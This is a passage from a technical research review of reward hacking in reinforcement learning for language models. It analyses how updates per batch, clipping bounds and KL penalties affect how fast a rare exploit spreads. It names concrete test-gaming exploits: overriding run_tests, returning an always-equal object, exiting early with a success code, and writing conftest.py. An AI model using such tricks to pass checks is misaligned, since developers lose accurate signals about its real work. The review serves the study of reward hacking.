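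The Skywork team tested both forms of reuse on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, also without a KL penalty. With two or four updates per batch, entropy fell close to zero within a few training steps, whether the extra updates came from mini-batches or from repeated passes. Test performance then stopped improving consistently. Runs that made a single update on equally small batches of fresh rollouts kept their entropy, so smaller mini-batches alone did not explain the collapse. Making the batch four times as large, while still splitting it into four mini-batches, did not prevent it.

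Developers save little time by avoiding extra updates on long reasoning tasks. A thousand training steps took the Skywork team 116 hours with one update per batch and 118 hours with four, because most of the time went to generating responses.

The effect of extra updates on final performance varies. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) reports that entropy fell more slowly with one update per batch than with four, but the final score was slightly lower (59.65 against 60.24). *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), a study of search agents, found that splitting larger batches into more updates generally hurt Qwen3-8B but not Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

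Lower entropy does not show which responses have become rarer, since a policy can settle on an exploit as well as on honest solutions. But if it settles on honest solutions first, an undiscovered exploit will usually become less likely. An exploit that starts at p = 0.00001 has a 64% chance of appearing in the 400-step run considered earlier. If falling entropy cuts p to a tenth of that value after the first 50 steps, the chance drops to about 20%. More updates per batch can therefore make an early exploit spread faster, but they can also prevent an exploit that would have appeared later.

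In the theorem-proving runs, extra passes increased variety instead of reducing it. The KL weight of 0.10 may account for the difference, since the runs that lost entropy fastest in the other two studies had no KL penalty. He et al. also measured variety by counting different proofs, not by entropy, and a model can produce many different proofs even when most of its token choices are nearly certain.

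### No direct test yet

No study from 2026 appears to have varied the number of updates per batch and measured reward hacking. In the closest one, *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) built a simulator to predict when hacking takes over and collected 325 training runs to fit and test it. Most of the runs used the LeetCode problems and the run_tests loophole from Wong and colleagues' experiments. Deng and colleagues varied the learning rate, the number of rollouts per prompt, the KL weight and the order of the problems.

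Their learning-rate results are indirect evidence, because a higher learning rate, like repeated updates, moves the policy further per batch. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of all rollouts are hacks, and assign the final step to runs that never reach it. At a learning rate of 0.00003, less than half the usual 0.00007, the simulator predicted the median onset of the ten Qwen3-4B runs with zero error, and so did random samples of five of those runs. This exact agreement suggests that most of the runs never reached onset. The growth law predicts that takeover takes 2.3 times as long at the lower rate, or about 190 to 230 steps instead of the normal 80 to 100. The 4B runs with this loophole lasted 193 steps on average, near the low end of that range.

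A higher learning rate is an imperfect stand-in for extra updates because it makes each update larger without reusing any rollouts. A more direct test would be to train on the same problems with one, two and four updates per batch at a fixed KL weight, and record when the first rewarded hack occurs and how long it then takes to reach takeover. The test would also need to compare runs at equal numbers of updates, because four updates per batch give the policy four times as many updates from the same number of rollouts.

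## Does a higher upper clipping bound let rare exploits grow faster?

Several updates on one batch can keep raising an exploit's probability until the ratio of its new probability to its old one passes the upper clipping bound. A higher bound allows more growth, mainly for rare exploits and only when the trainer makes more than one update per batch. The extra growth is also smaller than the size of the bound suggests.

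### What the bound does to a rewarded token

For a token with a positive advantage A and a probability ratio r, the clipped part of GRPO's objective simplifies to

$$A\cdot\min(r,\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}).$$

The clipped objective stops increasing once a token's probability reaches 1 + ε times its value at sampling, so beyond that point the token's own reward no longer raises its probability.

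*DAPO* illustrates this with two tokens, with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9. An upper clipping bound of 0.2 limits them to 0.012 and 1.08. Since no probability can exceed 1, the common token can rise to 0.999 without being clipped, which cuts the combined probability of all its alternatives from 10% to 0.1%. The rare token stops receiving a gradient once its probability has risen by 0.2 percentage points. Raising the bound to 0.28 raises this token's limit only to 0.0128.

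The last column of the table shows how far a token's logit must rise to reach the limit when the bound is 0.2.

| Probability at sampling | Limit at 0.2 | Limit at 0.28 | Rise in logit to reach the limit at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0012 | 0.00128 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | none | 1.79 |
| 0.9 | none | none | unreachable |

If training raises two tokens' logits by the same amount, the rarer token reaches its clipping limit first. A token whose probability starts above 0.83 can never reach the limit at an upper bound of 0.2, and this threshold falls to 0.78 at a bound of 0.28.

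### An exploit that grows as fast as the bound allows

Suppose an exploit depends on a single token with a probability of 0.001, and every batch raises that probability exactly to the limit. Reaching 0.5 then takes

$$n=\frac{\ln 500}{\ln(1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})}$$

batches, which is about 34 at a bound of 0.2, 25 at DAPO's 0.28 and 18 at the 0.4 that NVIDIA used. Moving from 0.2 to 0.28 saves about a quarter of the time.

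Clipping usually applies to each token separately, so it restrains an exploit less if the exploit involves several unlikely tokens. The probability of a sequence of three rare tokens can grow by a factor of 1.2³ = 1.73 per batch with an upper bound of 0.2, and by 1.28³ = 2.10 with a bound of 0.28. If each token starts at a probability of 0.1, the sequence starts at 0.001 and can reach 0.5 in about 11 batches with a bound of 0.2, or about 8 with a bound of 0.28.

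Actual growth differs from these figures for several reasons. An exploit that is absent from a batch has no term in the objective, so a higher bound does not directly help it. At p = 0.001 and 256 rollouts per batch, 77% of batches contain no exploit. Including the wait for batches that contain one, the single-token times rise from 34 to about 50 batches with the lower bound and from 25 to about 37 with the higher bound.

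The bound also has almost no effect with only one update per batch. The Olmo 3 reasoning models were trained with a raised bound of 0.272 and one update per batch, so the higher bound probably made little difference. Hacking did not require a higher bound in Wong and colleagues' on-policy LeetCode runs.

Finally, the probability ratio can exceed the bound, because the update that crosses it takes full effect. The next table shows this in the two-option model, with 16 groups of 16 rollouts, η = 3, p = 0.001 and repeated passes over the whole batch. Each exploit is in a different group.

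| Exploits in the batch | Growth before clipping at 0.2 | Growth before clipping at 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5% (4 updates) | 28.4% (5 updates) |
| 2 | 21% (2 updates) | 35% (3 updates) |
| 3 | 34% (2 updates) | 34% (2 updates) |
| 5 | 25% (1 update) | 67% (2 updates) |

With three exploits, the second update moves the probability past both bounds, so the higher bound has no effect. With five, the first update leaves the probability between the two bounds, and the higher bound allows a second, larger step. With only one exploit, the higher bound speeds growth only if there are at least five updates per batch.

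With four updates per batch, the exploit's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 in roughly 22 batches with an upper bound of 0.28 and roughly 25 with a bound of 0.2, averaged over the number of exploits a batch is likely to contain. The higher bound therefore saves about a tenth of the time, less than half the saving implied by the formula for growth at the limit. The saving depends on η, because larger steps overshoot the bound by more.

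### DAPO's evidence for raising the bound

The DAPO team raised the bound because its early runs lost entropy quickly and some groups contained nearly identical responses. The team measured the probabilities of tokens that hit the upper bound and found a mean below 0.2. This measurement supports the claim that the bound mostly restrains low-probability tokens, although the arithmetic above already makes that likely. It does not show that relaxing the bound on those tokens improves the model.

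After the team raised the upper bound to 0.28, entropy stayed higher and responses became more varied. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an effect in the same direction. The team left the lower bound at 0.2 because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens toward zero.

Raising the upper clipping bound had a modest effect on accuracy. The team added its techniques one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, averaging accuracy over 32 attempts at each problem.

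| Recipe | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30 |
| + no loss on responses cut off for length | 36 |
| + clip-higher | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for excessive length | 41 |
| + averaging the loss over tokens | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

Clip-higher raised the AIME score by two percentage points, which is 0.6 of a problem out of the year's 30. The table gives one score per recipe, with no repeated runs. The team added its changes cumulatively, so the gain from clip-higher also depends on the order of the changes. These scores are for solving math problems legitimately, and the team did not measure reward hacking.

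Dynamic sampling, which accounts for the largest gain in the table, may help a rare exploit spread more than clip-higher does. It discards groups in which every response passes or every response fails, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. On problems that the model never solves honestly, a group survives only if it contains an exploit. If all 16 groups in a batch came from such problems and contained one exploit each, a single update would roughly double the exploit's probability in the two-option model. Ordinarily, groups from problems that the model sometimes solves would fill much of the batch and dilute this effect. But if hacking speeds up after a project adopts the whole DAPO recipe, dynamic sampling is a possible cause along with the higher bound.

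### A looser bound on very hard problems

A rare correct solution to a very hard problem can stand in for a rare exploit, as the rare proofs did in the theorem-proving runs. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested whether a higher bound helps such solutions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems that it almost never solved, even in many attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. Ordinary training eventually produced some reward on about 6% of the problems.

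Raising the upper bound increased entropy, in some cases until the model was exploring almost at random, but did not meaningfully increase the share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts. The outcome was very sensitive to the value of the bound.

Qu and colleagues attribute this to uneven learning across the tokens of a long solution. A higher bound permits a larger increase for the unlikely tokens in a rare successful response, but one or a few gradient steps cannot make the model reproduce the whole response. In reasoning models, the tokens that gain most are often words such as "Wait" or "maybe", which signal a change of approach and leave many possible continuations. The model becomes less confident in its usual choices without having learned the successful alternative. Over many steps, this makes the entropy grow out of control. Qu and colleagues add that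 this would not happen if the update either fitted the rare solution completely or ignored it.

This account probably applies less well to short exploits. A correct proof or calculation may need hundreds of good choices, while an exploit such as overriding `run_tests` may depend on a few tokens followed by routine code. A few gradient steps are much more likely to teach the model those tokens than a long solution. An exploit that requires a long sequence of unusual steps would be more like the solutions in *POPE*, and a looser bound might only make the model more erratic.

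The listed training settings give clip ratios of 0 and 5.0, a far wider range than DAPO's, so the experiment may be weak evidence about the effect of raising the upper bound only from 0.2 to 0.28. Training also ran asynchronously, so clipping could apply even the first time a rollout was used.

In a smaller test with a single hard problem, reward often stayed at zero until the model happened to succeed once, and training then quickly reinforced that success. A higher upper clipping bound could have sped up the reinforcement but not the wait for the first success.

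### What clipping favours when rewards are random

If clipping limits rare tokens but not common ones, it might strengthen common behaviour even when the reward is unrelated to quality. Researchers have tested this with random rewards and disagree about the result.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 by coin flip. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with a rise of 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. Accuracy also rose, at different speeds, when the probability of reward was 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001, but it didn't change when the probability was zero.

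The model's increased use of Python code could explain the gain. Before training, 65% of its solutions contained Python code, which it wrote as part of its reasoning and could not run. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training on random rewards, 95.6% of its solutions contained code.

Clipping in the objective could have amplified this habit. With coin-flip rewards, positive and negative advantages are equally likely, so without clipping the updates cancel on average. But once a token's probability rises above 1.2 times its original value, its rewarded copies contribute nothing, while its unrewarded copies still push it down. Once it falls below 0.8 times that value, only the rewarded copies count, and they push it up. A token that starts with probability 0.9 can fall below the lower bound but can't reach the upper one, which would require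 a probability above 1, so clipping can only correct it upward, whereas rare tokens receive corrections in both directions.

To test the explanation, Shao and colleagues removed clipping by switching it off in the code, by enlarging the mini-batches so that each batch had one update, or by shrinking the batches to the same end. Over 650 steps, the model trained with clipping gained about 21 points and wrote more code, while the models trained without it showed no robust improvement. However, further unclipped runs with other random seeds were unstable, and some reached high accuracy. In the first version of the paper, they left the exact mechanism open, but in the abstract of the February 2026 revision they state more firmly that the clipping bias can amplify behaviour learned in pretraining.

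*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also attributes the effect to clipping, but argues that clipping amplifies memorised answers. The tokens in these answers tend to have high probabilities, and a token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can't reach because no probability exceeds 1. On this view, random rewards helped Qwen recall test answers it had seen in pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, cites supporting evidence. Given 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, while Llama 3.1 8B managed 3.8%.

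Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that the clipping bias explains the gains. They repeated the experiment with the same model, training data and main settings, including a clip bound of 0.2 and no KL penalty. The only deliberate change was a prompt telling the model to put its final answer in a box. In several independent runs, training without clipping often improved accuracy, and training with clipping could reduce it.

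They also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Using an average rate of 0.1%, they calculated that the unclipped learning signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from upper clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares average sizes. With random rewards, the unclipped signal points in random directions that tend to cancel, whereas a bias from clipping can accumulate. If the signal were independent from step to step and the bias always pointed the same way, their accumulated effects would be equal in size after about 17² ≈ 290 steps, which is within the length of these runs.

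Clipping did clearly affect entropy, which fell in the clipped runs and rose in the unclipped ones. Chen and colleagues derive a related result for a choice between two options. Without clipping, random rewards should on average make the options' probabilities more equal if one starts above about 82%, and less equal if both start between 18% and 82%.

They attribute the gains to the strength of the model, because a model that is usually right gives few wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. If $n_c$ of the G responses are correct, the correct ones lose an expected $n_c(G-n_c)/G$ in total advantage under random rewards (before division by the standard deviation). For a group of 16, that is 4 when half are correct and 0.94 when 15 are. The formula is symmetrical, so the loss is also small when almost every answer is wrong. It therefore supports their explanation only for models that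 are right more than half the time. Consistent with this explanation, a strong distilled Llama model improved with random rewards, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not show similar gains. Without clipping, the Llama model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps but collapsed soon after step 150, when its gradients exploded.

Unclipped training also produced large gains in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025). But the reward there carried information because it depended on the response's format and length. The result therefore doesn't settle what happens with coin-flip rewards.

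A later experiment suggests that both explanations are incomplete. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when training had moved to more selective data. They used each checkpoint to generate responses to synthetic arithmetic problems, assigned random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on the same responses and rewards. Each row of the table covers 16 runs of 500 updates.

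| Checkpoint that wrote the responses | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain, percentage points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical data, so the number of wrong answers rewarded by chance cannot explain the difference. Memorised test answers are also unlikely to explain it, since the problems were synthetic. Mao and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on what the starting model can already do with the information in the prompt. The gains were erratic across twelve checkpoints from the later phase, with the average change ranging from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Their experiment compares starting models and does not isolate clipping,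 but they point out that clipping can be switched on without taking effect, which makes studies harder to compare.

*Checking the Checkers* calls the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. But some unclipped runs improved, which is good evidence that random rewards can raise accuracy without a clipping bias. Clipping may still make common behaviour more dominant, as the falling entropy suggests, even if it isn't the main reason accuracy rose.

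### A rare exploit and a common one

The dispute over random rewards matters little for an exploit that is the only way to pass. The checker rewards such an exploit every time, so its advantage is positive in every group where another response fails. That consistent push should far outweigh a bias from clipping. The bound could still hold back an exploit even though few tokens are clipped, because the exploit may depend on one or two tokens in a response of several thousand, and those could be among the few that are clipped.

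Random rewards are a better comparison when exploits compete with honest solutions. If both pass, the reward doesn't favour either. A bias toward common behaviour would then lower the hack fraction while the exploit is rare and raise it once the exploit dominates. The common behaviour isn't always the better one. In Shao and colleagues' tests, a fine-tuned OLMo-2 model used code in 98% of its solutions, although it was right 21% of the time with code and 40% without.

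A higher bound can slow a rare exploit when it competes with a common honest solution. In the theorem-proving example, the common proof reached its limit first. With a bound of 0.2, its probability could rise from 0.60 to 0.72 before its gradient stopped. With a bound of 0.28, the limit is about 0.77, so the common proof could keep taking probability from the rarer alternative for longer. DAPO's finding that clipped tokens are mostly improbable suggests that this is not usually what happens, but it could be usual on problems that the model often solves.

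Once an exploit's key token has a probability above 0.83, neither bound limits its growth, so lowering the bound from 0.28 to 0.2 would not slow it. A higher bound might then help the honest solution recover. Suppose developers repair the checker after the honest choice's probability has fallen to 0.05. If that probability then grew as fast as the bound allows, it would need about 13 batches to return to 0.5 at a bound of 0.2, and about 9 at 0.28.

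## In theory, how strongly does a KL penalty hold back an exploit?

A large enough KL weight can stop an exploit permanently because the penalty grows with the total distance from the reference model, while clipping can only slow the exploit down. But when the exploit is the only way to earn the reward, the KL weights in published recipes are too small to stop it and barely slow it down.

### The optimum

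Suppose training could find the policy that maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Let R(y) be the reward of response y, and define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for R(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]=\beta\ln Z-\beta D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*].$$

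The first term on the right is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a similar short proof, where β is the inverse of the weight used here.

If an exploit earns a reward of 1 and every other response earns 0, its probability at the optimum satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\ln\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}+\frac{1}{\beta}.$$

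The optimum therefore raises the exploit's logit by exactly 1/β. The table applies this to two exploits.

| β | Exploit share if the reference rate is 1 in 1,000 | Exploit share if it is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 2.2% |
| 0.15 | 44% | 0.08% |
| 0.2 | 12.9% | 0.015% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | under 0.001% |

Keeping the more common exploit below 10% requires a β above about 0.21. The largest weight among the recipes compared earlier, OLMo 2's 0.1, is less than half of that. Doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the exploit's share from 96% to 13%. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so a reward of 3 for passing would triple every threshold. If the checker also rewards honest solutions, the same factor multiplies their probability, so the ratio of exploits to honest solutions among rewarded answers stays the same as in the reference model.

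*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives a more general limit. Under exact gradient ascent from the reference model, the divergence never exceeds (1 − initial pass rate)/β, and the hack rate can change by at most the square root of half the divergence. For the exploit with a reference rate of 0.001, this guarantees a change of less than 10 percentage points only if β is at least about 50, so the limit is much too loose to guide the choice of β here. Moya and colleagues also point out that the penalty limits how far the hack rate moves, but not whether it rises or falls. If the reference model already hacks often, staying close to it preserves the hacking.

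### The price of adopting an exploit

A policy that always uses the exploit has a KL divergence from the reference model of ln(1/0.001), or about 6.9 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. At β = 0.02, the penalty for always using the exploit is 0.14, while the gain in reward is almost 1. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.69, which is still smaller than the gain. The two are equal at a β of about 0.145, where the optimal policy uses the exploit half the time.

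The KL divergence grows slowly when the exploit's probability first rises. Raising that probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds only 0.014 nats, and raising it from 0.001 to 0.1 adds 0.37. This is why the optimum always lies above the reference probability, however large β is.

Only tokens whose probabilities change add to the divergence. An exploit that needs one token with a probability of 0.001 adds the same amount as one that needs two tokens at about 0.032 each, and routine code after them adds nothing. GRPO averages both the advantage and the penalty over a response's tokens, so response length does not change the balance between them.

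Replacing the reference model weakens the penalty on an exploit that the policy has already started using. Suppose β = 0.21 has held the exploit at about 10%, and the developers then make the current policy the new reference, as NVIDIA did in *Scaling Up RL* when the penalty began to dominate. The KL divergence for a policy that always uses the exploit falls from 6.9 nats to 2.3, and with the same β, the optimal policy now uses the exploit about 93% of the time.

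A fixed β penalizes each nat of divergence by the same amount, but developers can also adjust β during training to hold the total divergence near a target. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first work to train language models from human feedback did this. A target of 0.37 nats would cap this exploit at 10% whatever its reward, if β could adjust fast enough. Divergence from honest learning would also count toward the target.

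### The pull during training

The optimum says where training would end, but a run may stop long before that. How much the penalty slows an exploit depends on its gradient. For a sampled token, GRPO's penalty is ρ − ln ρ − 1, where ρ is the token's reference probability divided by its current probability. Differentiating with respect to the log of the current probability gives 1 − ρ. At the first update on a batch, the number that multiplies the token's log-probability gradient is therefore

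$$A+\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1\right).$$

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive the same penalty gradient. The penalty term is zero at the start of training, −β/2 when a token's probability has doubled, and −0.9β after a tenfold rise. It never falls below −β, however far the exploit has spread.

If only one response in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is 3.87. At DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04, the KL penalty can cancel at most 1% of that advantage, and at a β of 0.1 it can cancel at most 2.6%. The penalty could reverse the update on a token in that response only if β were above 3.87.

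The penalty also acts in groups that contain no exploit, where every advantage is zero. In the two-option model, averaged over all samples, the penalty exerts an expected pull of −β(p − p_ref) on the exploit's logit, while the reward exerts an expected push of about 3.87p when p is small. At β = 0.1, p takes about 1.5% longer to rise from 0.001 to 0.5, roughly 272/η steps instead of 268/η. At β = 0.001, the value Wong and colleagues used in their LeetCode runs, the delay would be too small to notice. These figures describe a single decision in isolation, and only runs that vary β on hackable tasks can test them.

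### When most rollouts succeed

As the exploit spreads, its advantage shrinks. In a large group, it falls to 0.33 when 90% of rollouts pass and to 0.10 when 99% do. By then, the penalty on the exploit's token is close to its maximum of β, so it can finally balance the advantage.

Vojnovic and Yun work out where this happens by looking for policies that the update leaves unchanged. They ignore clipping and consider a question with two possible answers, one of which earns more reward. In large groups, the better-rewarded answer ends with a probability of at least

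$$\frac{1}{1+\beta^2},$$

whatever its reference probability, as long as that is not zero. At β = 0.1 this is 99%. With groups of two and fixed rewards, the minimum is 1 − β, or 90%. For groups of 16, the two-option model gives about 97%. At 0.04, the default that they report for the TRL training library, the large-group figure is 99.8%, and they conclude that the final policy may mostly reflect the reward. That is good news if the reward is correct.

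Mroueh analyses the same problem with the exact KL divergence in place of GRPO's version. In his scheme, each iteration fully solves the optimisation using advantages from the previous policy. If the previous policy earned the reward with probability p, the next one's probability of earning it satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{next}}}{1-p_{\text{next}}}=\ln\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}+\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

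apart from a small constant that he adds under the square root to avoid division by zero. A fixed point is a value of p that the iteration leaves unchanged. Mroueh proves that every fixed point is above p_ref, so even a large penalty leaves some amplification.

This is the formula for the optimum with β multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of the rewards. The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward is at most 0.5, so dividing the rewards by it at least halves the effective weight of the penalty. When almost every rollout passes, or almost none does, the effective weight is close to zero. This is why p = 1 is almost always a fixed point in Mroueh's analysis, and why the formula for raw rewards is only a guide to GRPO.

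There can be more than one fixed point, so the exploit's final probability can depend on the path training takes. For example, with β = 1 and a reference probability of 0.001, small updates should raise the exploit's probability to about 6%, the lowest fixed point, and no further. In Mroueh's scheme, the large advantage of a rare success raises it almost to 100% in the first iteration, and it stays there. At β = 5, he finds that the sequence of probabilities never converges.

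Mroueh also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with β = 0.1 and ten updates per batch. At that weight, the theory predicts near-certain success on practically every question the model sometimes solves, but average success on the test questions rose only from 21% to 37.5% in one pass through the training data. Success quickly reached 100% on some questions, oscillated on others, and hardly moved on those the model never solved at first. Mroueh attributes the remaining gap to computational and statistical errors. The fixed points give the direction of training, but a short run can end far from them.

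### The form of the penalty

Code for the KL penalty usually estimates KL from each sampled token in one of three ways. K1 is ln(π_θ/π_ref), K2 is half the square of K1, and K3 is GRPO's expression. K1 and K3 both average to the true KL. The penalty can go into the reward, where it changes the token's advantage, or directly into the loss, where the software differentiates it. *DeepSeekMath* put it in the loss to keep the advantage simple. If the penalty were subtracted from the reward before GRPO's normalisation, then in a group where every response failed, dividing by the standard deviation would turn tiny differences in KL into full-sized advantages, and β would cancel out.

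A KL estimate can be correct on average and still have the wrong gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain that changing the policy changes both the penalty on each sample and how often each sample appears. Differentiating the estimate captures only the first effect. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reaches the same results for the three estimates in the loss. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested K1 and K3 in both positions by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems, with β between 0.05 and 1.

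| Estimate and position | Average gradient | Result in Shah and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| K1 in the loss | zero | often unstable |
| K2 in the loss | correct for each token | not tested |
| K3 in the reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss (GRPO) | correct for a different divergence | stable |

With K1 in the loss, the penalty only adds noise, so it doesn't restrain exploits even when β is substantial. K3 in the loss does restrain them, but it follows the gradient of the KL divergence with the two models swapped. That divergence grows large when the policy stops giving responses that the reference model often gives, but grows much less when the policy learns an exploit that the reference model rarely produces.

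For an exploit token that has risen from 0.001 to nearly 1, the exact penalty contributes −6.9β to the update, compared with −β under GRPO. For the honest token it displaced, GRPO's penalty is the larger of the two. If that token has fallen from 0.999 to 0.001, GRPO's penalty adds 998β each time the policy samples it, while the exact penalty adds 6.9β. At β = 0.04, 998β is about ten times the advantage of a lone success, but the policy rarely samples the token, so GRPO's penalty pulls it back toward honest attempts through infrequent but very large corrections. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the original K3 estimate performs worst in this situation. DeepSeek now multiplies K3 by the probability ratio between the current and sampling policies, which restores the correct gradient.

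Tang and Munos show that, with raw rewards, the swapped divergence leads to a different optimum:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-R(y)},$$

where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. The next table combines their result with those of Mroueh and of Vojnovic and Yun, for an exploit with a reference probability of 0.001, large groups and small updates.

| Advantages | Gradient of the penalty | Exploit share at β = 0.04 | Exploit share at β = 0.1 | β that holds it at 10% |
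|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | exact KL | over 99.9% | 95.7% | 0.21 |
| Raw rewards | GRPO's | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| Normalised | exact KL | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.71 |
| Normalised | GRPO's | 99.8% | 99.0% | 3.0 |

Normalising the advantages raises the threshold by a factor of 3.3, and GRPO's gradient raises it by a further factor of 4.3. With both, developers would need a β of about 3 to hold the exploit at 10%, or about 2.6 with groups of 16. Both values are at least 26 times the largest KL weight in the recipes compared earlier.

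One advantage of GRPO's gradient at small β is that it preserves some honest attempts. With raw rewards and β = 0.04, 4% of responses would be honest, compared with about one in 70 million under the exact penalty. If developers later repaired the checker, the policy trained with GRPO's gradient would still produce honest attempts to learn from.

Experiments disagree about how much the choice of estimate matters. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics and found that K3 and a correct gradient gave similar reward for the same divergence. They suggest that the two divergences are nearly equal when the policy stays close to the reference. Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward consistently gave better accuracy than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the relative improvement for Qwen2.5-7B averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the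 training domain. Their KL penalty weights were mostly much larger than the 0.001 for which Tang and Munos show results, which may explain the difference. Neither group measured reward hacking. The choice could still matter for an exploit when the policy as a whole has barely moved, because the probability of the exploit's key token may have risen a thousandfold.

A token can lead to text to which the reference model assigns low probability. Tang and Munos show that penalties calculated token by token leave out this later divergence, even when the gradient for each token is correct. The omission should matter little for a short exploit such as overriding run_tests, but more for one whose first step looks ordinary and leads to a long, improbable continuation.

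Repeated updates on a batch add another error, because the samples no longer come from the current policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that even K2's gradient is then biased. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines which weights each form of the penalty needs to correct this error. Two recipes with the same β can therefore restrain an exploit to very different degrees.

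### Decisive tokens

A penalty strong enough to stop an exploit can also keep a model from learning an unfamiliar correct step. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied this with a GPT-2 model of 85 million parameters. They taught it to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step, then used reinforcement learning to train it on eight-digit numbers. The only reward was 1 for a correct final answer.

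Success depended on a few "critical tokens". For example, when copying an eight-digit number, the model had to write a comma and continue at a point where it had learned to close the bracket. A mistake there always led to a wrong answer. The pretrained model was much less certain about these tokens than about the rest of its output.

With the ordinary KL penalty, the probability of the right choice at these tokens rose but often fell back to its initial level. When Vassoyan and colleagues reduced the penalty wherever the pretrained model was uncertain, the probabilities stayed high and accuracy clearly improved. In a further test with nine random seeds, the improvement was small, with wide error margins, but it appeared across a broad range of settings.

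The experiment used a large penalty coefficient of 5. With a reward of 1, the formula for the optimum would let a decisive token's logit rise by only 0.2, enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.55, so the repeated return to the starting point is expected. Recipes for reasoning models use coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.1. The experiment shows that a strong penalty can block a decisive token, but it provides little evidence that these much smaller coefficients would.

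If the decisive token opens an exploit, the same pull would help the developers, and relaxing the penalty could undo that benefit. Vassoyan and colleagues multiplied the penalty at each token by the model's certainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised to the power 150. The effect of this change on an exploit would depend on where the exploit begins. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a choice between two equally likely tokens would lose almost all of its penalty. An exploit token with a probability of 0.001 would keep about 90% of its penalty where the model is otherwise sure of a single alternative, but would lose most of it where many other continuations are plausible.

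## What happened when the KL penalty was varied in environments that can be hacked?

On coding problems that models could almost never solve honestly, KL weights of up to 0.1 tended to delay hacking, but most runs still learned to hack. The penalty was much more effective against hacking on a task where honest answers also earned the reward. In other experiments that kept the training recipe fixed, changing the starting model or the checker could determine whether hacking appeared at all.

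### Three planted exploits

The most direct test comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which trained open models on competition programming problems from CodeContests and left three exploits open. A program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit early with the code that signals success, or write a file called conftest.py, which the testing framework loads automatically and which can change the reported results. The same three exploits worked throughout the training set. The system prompt described them and told the model not to use them.

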